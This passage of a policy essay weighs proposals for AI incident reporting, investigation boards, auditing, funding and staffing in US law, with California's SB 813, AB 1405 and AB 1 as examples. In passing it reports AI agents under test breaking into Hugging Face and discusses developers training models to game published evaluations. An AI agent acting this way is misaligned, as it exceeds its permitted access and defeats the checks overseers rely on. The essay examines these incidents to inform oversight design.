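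Ezell and colleagues propose leaving the full logs with the company and keeping them for longer where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This seems better than keeping every conversation for the same long period.

### Secrets, dangerous details and lawsuits

Warner's bill would exempt the reports from public records laws and preserve the legal protection of trade secrets in them. NIST would publish a database of incidents, but it would have to hide the identities of those affected unless they agreed to be named. Before publishing a safety incident, it would have to consult the developer or provider of the system. This could prevent mistakes, but the bill sets no time limit for the consultation, so a company that disliked an entry could delay its publication. A deadline of two or three weeks would prevent this.

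Croxton and colleagues would let people reveal their identity only to the staff who run the system. They would also give companies earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports if they shared redacted versions of their own. This access would be of little use at first, when the database was nearly empty, so the government might have to begin with compulsory reports.

An incident report might contain dangerous details, such as the exact prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, or a security flaw that nobody has repaired. An agency that promises confidentiality may still fail to protect this information. In October 2026, a leak exposed the contact details of staff at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The safest course is to leave the most dangerous material with the developer. The developer could report which safeguard failed and what kind of help the model gave,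 but keep the prompt itself under a legal duty to preserve it. Analysts would lose some ability to compare attacks on different models, but the theft of the agency's database would do much less damage.

Lawsuits are a harder problem. Thierer said that reporting could expose companies to litigation. Jeanmarie replied that a good system would reduce this risk, because a company that learned from reports and improved its product could show a court that it had acted reasonably. That is true if the company acts quickly, but if it reported a fault and left it in place for six months, the report would help the plaintiff. Companies cannot always know in advance how quickly they will fix a fault, so many lawyers would advise them not to report voluntarily.

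Confidentiality alone does not protect companies that report incidents from enforcement or lawsuits. Croxton and colleagues suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution against the companies that reported them. Companies would want a firmer promise. *AI Incident Reporting* attributes the success of aviation's confidential reporting scheme partly to the limited immunity that the scheme usually gives people who report. Congress could similarly stop agencies and private plaintiffs from using voluntary reports as evidence. Courts would still have access to the underlying logs, so people who had been harmed could still prove their case. Compulsory reports should get less protection, because companies have to file them anyway.

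To protect employees, Croxton and colleagues propose that employers should not be allowed to stop staff from reporting an incident to the government or punish them for doing so.

### Who reads the reports

An incident database does not help much if nobody analyses the reports. The FDA has published reports on medical devices for decades, yet researchers had to do a lot of work to find out what the reports on AI devices contained. Under Warner's bill, NIST would review each report, identify the factors that contributed to the incident, and give priority to severe cases, critical infrastructure and widely used systems.

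NIST, which already houses CAISI, is a plausible choice because companies are used to working with it. But backlogs are a concern. NIST maintains a national database of software security flaws, and AI tools are now finding so many that Warner's bill would have NIST draw up a plan to reform the database and start using AI to describe the entries. Incident reports could overwhelm the agency in the same way.

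A rough estimate suggests that a well-funded office could cope. Suppose it receives 200,000 reports a year and an analyst needs five minutes to sort each one. That is about 16,700 hours, or ten people who each work 1,700 hours a year. If 1% of the reports deserve 15 hours of closer study, that takes another 30,000 hours, or 18 people. At $250,000 per person with overheads, the 28 analysts would cost

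28 × $250,000 = $7 million a year

Croxton and colleagues estimate that their whole system would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, which would be enough to cover the analysts. The estimate excludes software, legal staff and tests on the models. For comparison, a federal programme for compulsory reporting of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure received $73.9 million in fiscal year 2024.

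Besides funding, the analysts need a way to act on their findings. Croxton and colleagues would let staff follow up credible threats and alert other agencies. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further, proposing that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system and notify a government agency of incidents afterwards. The agency would then take part in changing the developer's safety and security procedures. This would make reports more likely to lead to repairs, but it would also make the agency a regulator, and companies would probably be less frank with it.

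Congress could end up dividing this work between departments. Moran and Representative Ted Lieu have also proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let DHS order companies to suspend or slow dangerous models, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Lieu's office. If both bills passed as proposed, the Commerce Department would receive reports under one law while DHS gave emergency orders under the other. Moran's reporting bill permits agencies to share information, but in an emergency they would need to do so within hours.

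### Who investigates

Even a good incident report may not explain why a system failed, so CSET recommends an independent agency that could uncover facts that were not apparent when the company filed it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had already proposed an AI counterpart to the NTSB, a National Algorithms Safety Board, in 2017.

The closest US precedent for a national system of AI incident investigation was the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set it up in 2021, and government officials and private experts served on it part-time. It had no power to fine companies or compel them to hand over evidence. It completed three reviews, including one of a 2023 break-in at Microsoft in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials.

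That review is good evidence for having an outside investigator. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a crucial digital key. It admitted to the board in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only the following March, after repeated questions from the board. The board concluded that the break-in had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. But neither Microsoft nor the board established how the hackers got the key.

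The board had other weaknesses. Biden ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, a major breach of government networks, but it began with a different incident. Some of its members worked for technology companies, which could create conflicts of interest when the board investigated a competitor. While Congress considered a new design for the board, DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) examined how it should choose and investigate incidents, and where in government it belonged.

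Congress had not settled on one when the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* reported that the board was then studying Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. Because an executive order had created the board, the administration could end its work mid-investigation without asking Congress.

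Lawmakers from both parties proposed a replacement board in November 2026 that would cover AI as well as cybersecurity. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to a series of technology outages. Establishing the board by an act of Congress would make it harder to abolish, although a president could still leave its seats empty and Congress could cut its budget. To do better than the old board, it would need full-time investigators, the power to demand records, and the freedom to choose its own cases.

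Having one board investigate both cyberattacks and AI failures makes sense for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which was both a cyberattack and a failure to control AI agents. But a board of security experts may keep choosing to investigate break-ins. It might never examine a hiring tool that rejects women or a medical program that misses strokes, and it would lack the right specialists if it did. Congress could reduce this problem by reserving some seats for experts in other fields and letting sector regulators refer cases to the board.

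The board would have to choose which incidents to investigate. If each investigation took five people six months, a staff of 50 could finish 20 a year, but there were dozens of agent incidents in 2026. The board should give priority to weaknesses that several companies may share.

On the day a serious report arrives, the office that receives it should also be able to order the company to preserve its logs and the model, so that the evidence still exists if the board later chooses to investigate.

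## Proposals for who should audit AI systems and who should pay

An investigation board can explain a failure only after it has happened. An audit can find the weakness earlier, if the auditor sees the relevant records and has no reason to overlook what they show. Both conditions depend largely on who chooses the auditor and who pays. Lawmakers are considering four arrangements, and some laws combine them:

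| | State employees | Private auditors licensed by the state | Evaluators the state places inside the company | Auditors the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The agency | The company, from a list the state approves | The state | The company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Usually the company | Taxpayers or developers, depending on the law | Usually the company |
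| Access | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | Whatever the law or the contract allows | Potentially continuous, including unreleased models | Whatever the company offers, unless a law requires more |
| Who sees the result | The agency, which may publish it | The company, and the state if the law says so | The state and usually the company | The company, which may keep it private |
| Main weakness | Too few skilled people | Lenient auditors attract more clients | Evaluators grow close to the company | Conflict of interest |

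### How each arrangement can fail

Government auditors can report problems without losing a client, and they can compare one developer with another. The closest example is the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to a model and test it. But an agency that can't hire enough specialists will test little, and some staff may be lenient with companies where they hope to work later. Government auditing also puts the secrets of competing companies in one place, so a single leak could expose all of them.

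Licensing lets the state use auditors it could not hire itself. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the federal government would license auditors, and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted records, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The government would receive the results and could refer problems to the attorney general. Developers would still choose among the licensed auditors, so lenient auditors would probably get more work than strict ones. The licensing agency would therefore have to repeat some of the audits itself, which would also require skilled staff.

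Evaluators inside a company can see problems as they develop. When agents being tested broke into Hugging Face in 2026, an evaluator on site could have asked for the logs the same day, while an auditor who visited once a year might have heard about it months later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect.

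That precaution needs a steady supply of replacement evaluators. Placing four evaluators at each of a dozen AI developers would take 48 people, more than the EU AI Office's whole safety unit had in July 2026. Evaluators who move between developers could also carry secrets with them, even without meaning to.

Most outside testing of frontier models still depends on the developer's consent. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily let outside evaluators test models before release. Charnock and colleagues found that these evaluators often get too little access, information and time to be confident in their results. A developer may not invite back an evaluator that complains too strongly. It may also withhold an unfavourable report, as some employers in New York City apparently did with audits of their hiring tools.

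Illinois's SB 315 tries to address some of these problems but lets developers choose their own auditors. The auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the yearly audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary of the report, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report itself. Developers therefore can't hide a bad result from the state, though they can still hire an auditor who is unlikely to report problems.

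There is good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for about half of 473 factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

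The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe. Still, random assignment and a common pool would be easy to copy. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the same committee analysis. Under its proposal, evaluators would publish their own review of a developer's risk report and say where they disagree with it.

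### What nine other industries do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how governments divide audits between public and private bodies elsewhere. They started with sectors that the US, the EU and the UK all classify as critical infrastructure, narrowed these to sectors with many patents, and picked a typical product or security system in each. This gave them nine cases:

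- safety certification of civil airliners
- authorisation of radio devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, at government contractors and in the electricity grid (three cases)
- large online platforms
- annual reports of public companies
- risk monitoring of financial products
- approval of medical software

All are American except online platforms, for which the study used the EU's rules because such audits are less common in the US.

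Stein and colleagues scored each industry on features that might explain who does the auditing. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few companies dominated the market and where audits were "critical". The study calls an audit critical when the risks are uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the company's claims are expensive to check, and the auditor has to handle sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

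The study turns this pattern into a three-step procedure for AI:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is very critical, independence comes first, which favours a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. If it is less critical, ask who already has the staff, expertise and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them.
3. Choose a suitable auditor for each part of the work: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

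Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. They would leave most black-box tests and audits of management and security to private firms. For example, government specialists should be directly involved in testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the possible harm is severe, the answer is uncertain, and the test results are themselves dangerous. Checking whether the developer trains its staff and follows its written procedures is much closer to ordinary corporate auditing, so a private firm could do it under public supervision. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees under this arrangement, though they call the estimate rough.

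The procedure is sensible, but the nine cases do not show that it works. By its own account, the study describes what governments do and does not measure how effective the audits are. It assumes that an arrangement works well when the auditor suits the conditions in the industry. Some of its measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to judge how much the public cares about an industry's risks.

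Aviation shows why the distinction between practice and effectiveness matters. The study lists aviation among the industries where public bodies do the most, yet the FAA let Boeing do most of the checking of the 737 MAX.

### Tests that developers learn to pass

Auditors also have to decide whether to publish their tests. If they do, outsiders can check the auditors' work, but developers can train their models to do well on the tests.

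*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulation of 40 monthly rounds. The simulated market contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of investor or funder, and 51 groups of customers. Each developer divides its budget between research, safety and its product. The evaluator then publishes scores, and the others respond. Language models make the organisations' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others.

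The simulation gives each AI model six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety. A test score is a weighted sum of these abilities, plus some random noise, and customers' satisfaction is another sum with different weights. A simplified example with two abilities shows what follows. Suppose a test gives reasoning a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while customers care about both equally. A model with 0.9 for reasoning and 0.5 for safety gets

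score = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

satisfaction = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

If the developer raises reasoning by 0.1, the score rises by 0.07. If it raises safety by 0.1 instead, the score rises by only 0.03, although customers benefit just as much. A developer that wants a high score will therefore work on reasoning, and the gap between score and satisfaction will grow.

The paper tests one intervention, keeping the test questions and their weights private. This narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most of the simulated tests but widened it on a few. Secrecy does not help if the hidden test gives even more weight to abilities that customers don't need.

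Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Their assumptions partly determine the result, because they chose different weights for tests and customers, so some gap was bound to appear. The simulation also does not show whether it would help for the state to choose or pay the evaluator. Its modest but useful suggestion is that auditors keep some tests private and check separately that the tests measure the harm the law is meant to prevent.

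### California builds an auditing profession

In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires AI developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a category of state-approved auditor called an independent verification organisation. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for approval by January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law. These auditors can accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must also be independent of the company in their operations and management. Each year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding.

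AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone paid to check the internal controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI. From January 2029, only registered auditors can sell or carry out these audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or send anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the same company in the subject of the audit. They must keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

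The law has two weaknesses. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could accept one days after finishing a favourable report. The law also has the auditor send the report to the company, so the state must rely on other laws, complaints or investigations to learn what it says.

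One useful provision requires auditors to list what they did not assess and any important gaps in their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard "AI Assurance Levels" for a similar purpose. Each level would make clear what a reader has to assume to trust the audit's conclusions. Readers could then easily tell a report based on a week of black-box testing from one based on months of work inside the company.

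California's legislature had repeatedly removed audit requirements from earlier bills. A draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Industry groups objected that the field had no agreed standards, no system for disciplining auditors and too few resources. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) nevertheless gave the state's limited resources and expertise as a reason to use private auditors.

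Creating the profession before requiring audits addresses the industry's objection but is slow. Developers may release many new models before the register opens in 2029, unless agencies speed up the work as Newsom has ordered. The report his administration published in November recommends mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California.

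AB 1, the bill introduced in December 2026, would go further by having the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that these evaluators would be third-party auditors. Developers could no longer pick a lenient auditor, and the state would have a way to check incident reports under SB 53.

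Evaluators seem to want clearer rules. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluation. Some signatories could gain work from such standards, though they would also have to meet them.

Massachusetts could require independent tests sooner. In July, its Senate passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill lacks it, and both chambers must agree by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

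### Who pays

The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405, which would create a register of auditors, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the whole cost, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. A large accounting firm could afford the higher fee, but a five-person laboratory with expertise in AI might not. Unless the state expects hundreds of registrations, it should probably pay part of the cost from general taxes.

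Developers can afford much more. Suppose the state places 48 evaluators with 12 developers, and each evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads. The bill is

48 × $500,000 ÷ 12 = $2 million per developer

which is 2% of the $100 million in research spending at which AB 1 would class a developer as large. For a company that spends several billion dollars it is a trivial sum. A levy in proportion to research spending would be fairer than a flat fee for this reason.

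A levy also protects the auditors' budget from legislators who want to save money, but it can make an agency too attentive to the companies that fund it. The FDA's user fees, for example, come with targets for how quickly the agency decides. To reduce this danger, the law should fix the levy in advance, so that a company can't withhold money after a bad report, and the agency should not have to negotiate its performance targets with the companies that pay.

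Tax funding keeps auditors independent of developers, but politicians can cut it after an election. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture of public money and industry fees. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed California ballot initiative would charge companies registration fees and annual assessments to support a commission that certifies independent evaluators.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

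Matching the pay at leading AI companies would be expensive. For the 36 people in the EU AI Office's safety unit, going from the Office's top advertised salary of about $120,000 to $1 million would cost an extra

36 × ($1,000,000 − $120,000) ≈ $32 million a year

That is more than half of the Office's budget. A levy on 12 developers could cover the cost at less than $3 million each, but few governments would want to justify paying a safety inspector several times the prime minister's salary.

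Regulators may not need to match industry pay. The UK's AI Security Institute has attracted senior people from leading AI companies while paying far less. Some specialists will accept less money for work they think is important, particularly if they get access to models that outsiders never see. Raising the EU's top salary to $300,000 would cost about $6.5 million a year for the same 36 people. Someone who took the job for two years would still give up $1.4 million, but that is less than they would give up at the current salary, so more people might accept.

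Several US financial regulators can already pay more than the general federal scale, and a 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists and technical specialists up to $400,000, the president's salary. But higher pay can't make up for the risk of losing the job after an election, as happened to some of the FDA's AI scientists in 2025.

Secondments bring in people who would not leave their careers permanently. US law lets universities and many nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for two years, with a possible two-year extension. Secondments work best when the lender does not develop frontier models. An engineer on loan from a developer knows how these systems fail, but should not inspect that developer or its competitors. Because the industry is so concentrated, that leaves little for the engineer to inspect, though they could still train permanent staff or help design tests.

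A shared team makes better use of the people a government does manage to hire. Suppose each of Britain's 13 or so regulators with an interest in AI has enough work for a machine-learning specialist one day a week. Together they need

13 × 1/5 = 2.6 full-time specialists

so a team of three could serve them all. If every regulator recruited its own, the country would need 13 specialists, each with little technical work on the other four days. The calculation breaks down in an emergency, when several regulators want the same three people at once, and a shared team has to learn each industry from the regulator it is helping. For rare skills, such as examining a model's internal computations, it is still the obvious solution.

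### Whether a licence protects the company

Critics worry that a state-approved audit could protect companies from lawsuits by the people they harm, and the 2025 version of SB 813 would have justified that worry. If a state-designated private body certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer was not liable unless the person suing showed otherwise. A lenient auditor could then have helped a company both release a model sooner and defend itself in court with the certificate.

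The final law drops the presumption. An audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that paid for a serious audit and fixed what it found has acted more carefully than one that did neither. But a jury may give a state-approved auditor's report more weight than it deserves. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. An honest auditor would report which dangers it looked for and what it found, and would avoid the word "safe".

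Licensing might also protect large developers from smaller competitors that can't afford audits. Supporters of AB 1 reply that its heaviest duties would fall on the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, argues that it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. It probably would, relative to companies well below the $100 million threshold. But a company just above the threshold would face most of the same duties as Google with far less money, which is another reason to charge companies in proportion to their size.

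Licensing auditors could also restrict competition among them. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on independence and competence. Those standards are strict about conflicts of interest but contain little on how to test a neural network. If developers mostly hire familiar accounting firms, the audits may check paperwork well but be poor at finding dangerous behaviour.

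### The nuclear regulator as a warning

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a regulator modelled on the FAA that could block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards. People who fear such a regulator usually point to the NRC, which licenses American nuclear reactors. Politicians and the public blame the NRC if a reactor it approved has an accident, but hardly anyone blames it for a reactor that was never built, even if a polluting coal plant runs in its place. The agency therefore has strong reasons to ask for another study. Most applicants pay for the staff time, at more than $300 an hour in 2025.

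The record gives this argument some support. In 2008 the company that led the expansion of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors, and it received its licences in 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, and were the first built from scratch in the US in more than 30 years. In 2024 Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

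But the licence took about four years, and construction took 11 more. The project cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and its main contractor went bankrupt during the project. These dates suggest that poor management and the industry's lack of recent experience caused much of the trouble, though the regulator may also be partly to blame, since NRC rules governed construction too. Cheap natural gas discouraged other utilities from building reactors.

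Weak safety can also block a technology. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and it shut the last three in 2023. An AI disaster could lead to bans that no careful regulator would have proposed. Air travel has grown enormously under the FAA, which shows that requiring approval before sale doesn't have to stifle an industry.

The comparison is most useful as a warning about delay. A nuclear reactor can run for 60 years, so its owner can recover from a four-year review, but the same review would amount to a ban on a frontier model, which may be out of date within a year. Evaluators who work inside the company can avoid much of this delay because they start during training instead of waiting for a finished application. If a government also wants to approve each release, it could set a deadline of, say, 30 days, but it would have to decide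 what happens if the review isn't finished by then. An agency with too few staff will end up approving dangerous models by default if companies may release them anyway, and will hold up safe models if companies have to wait.
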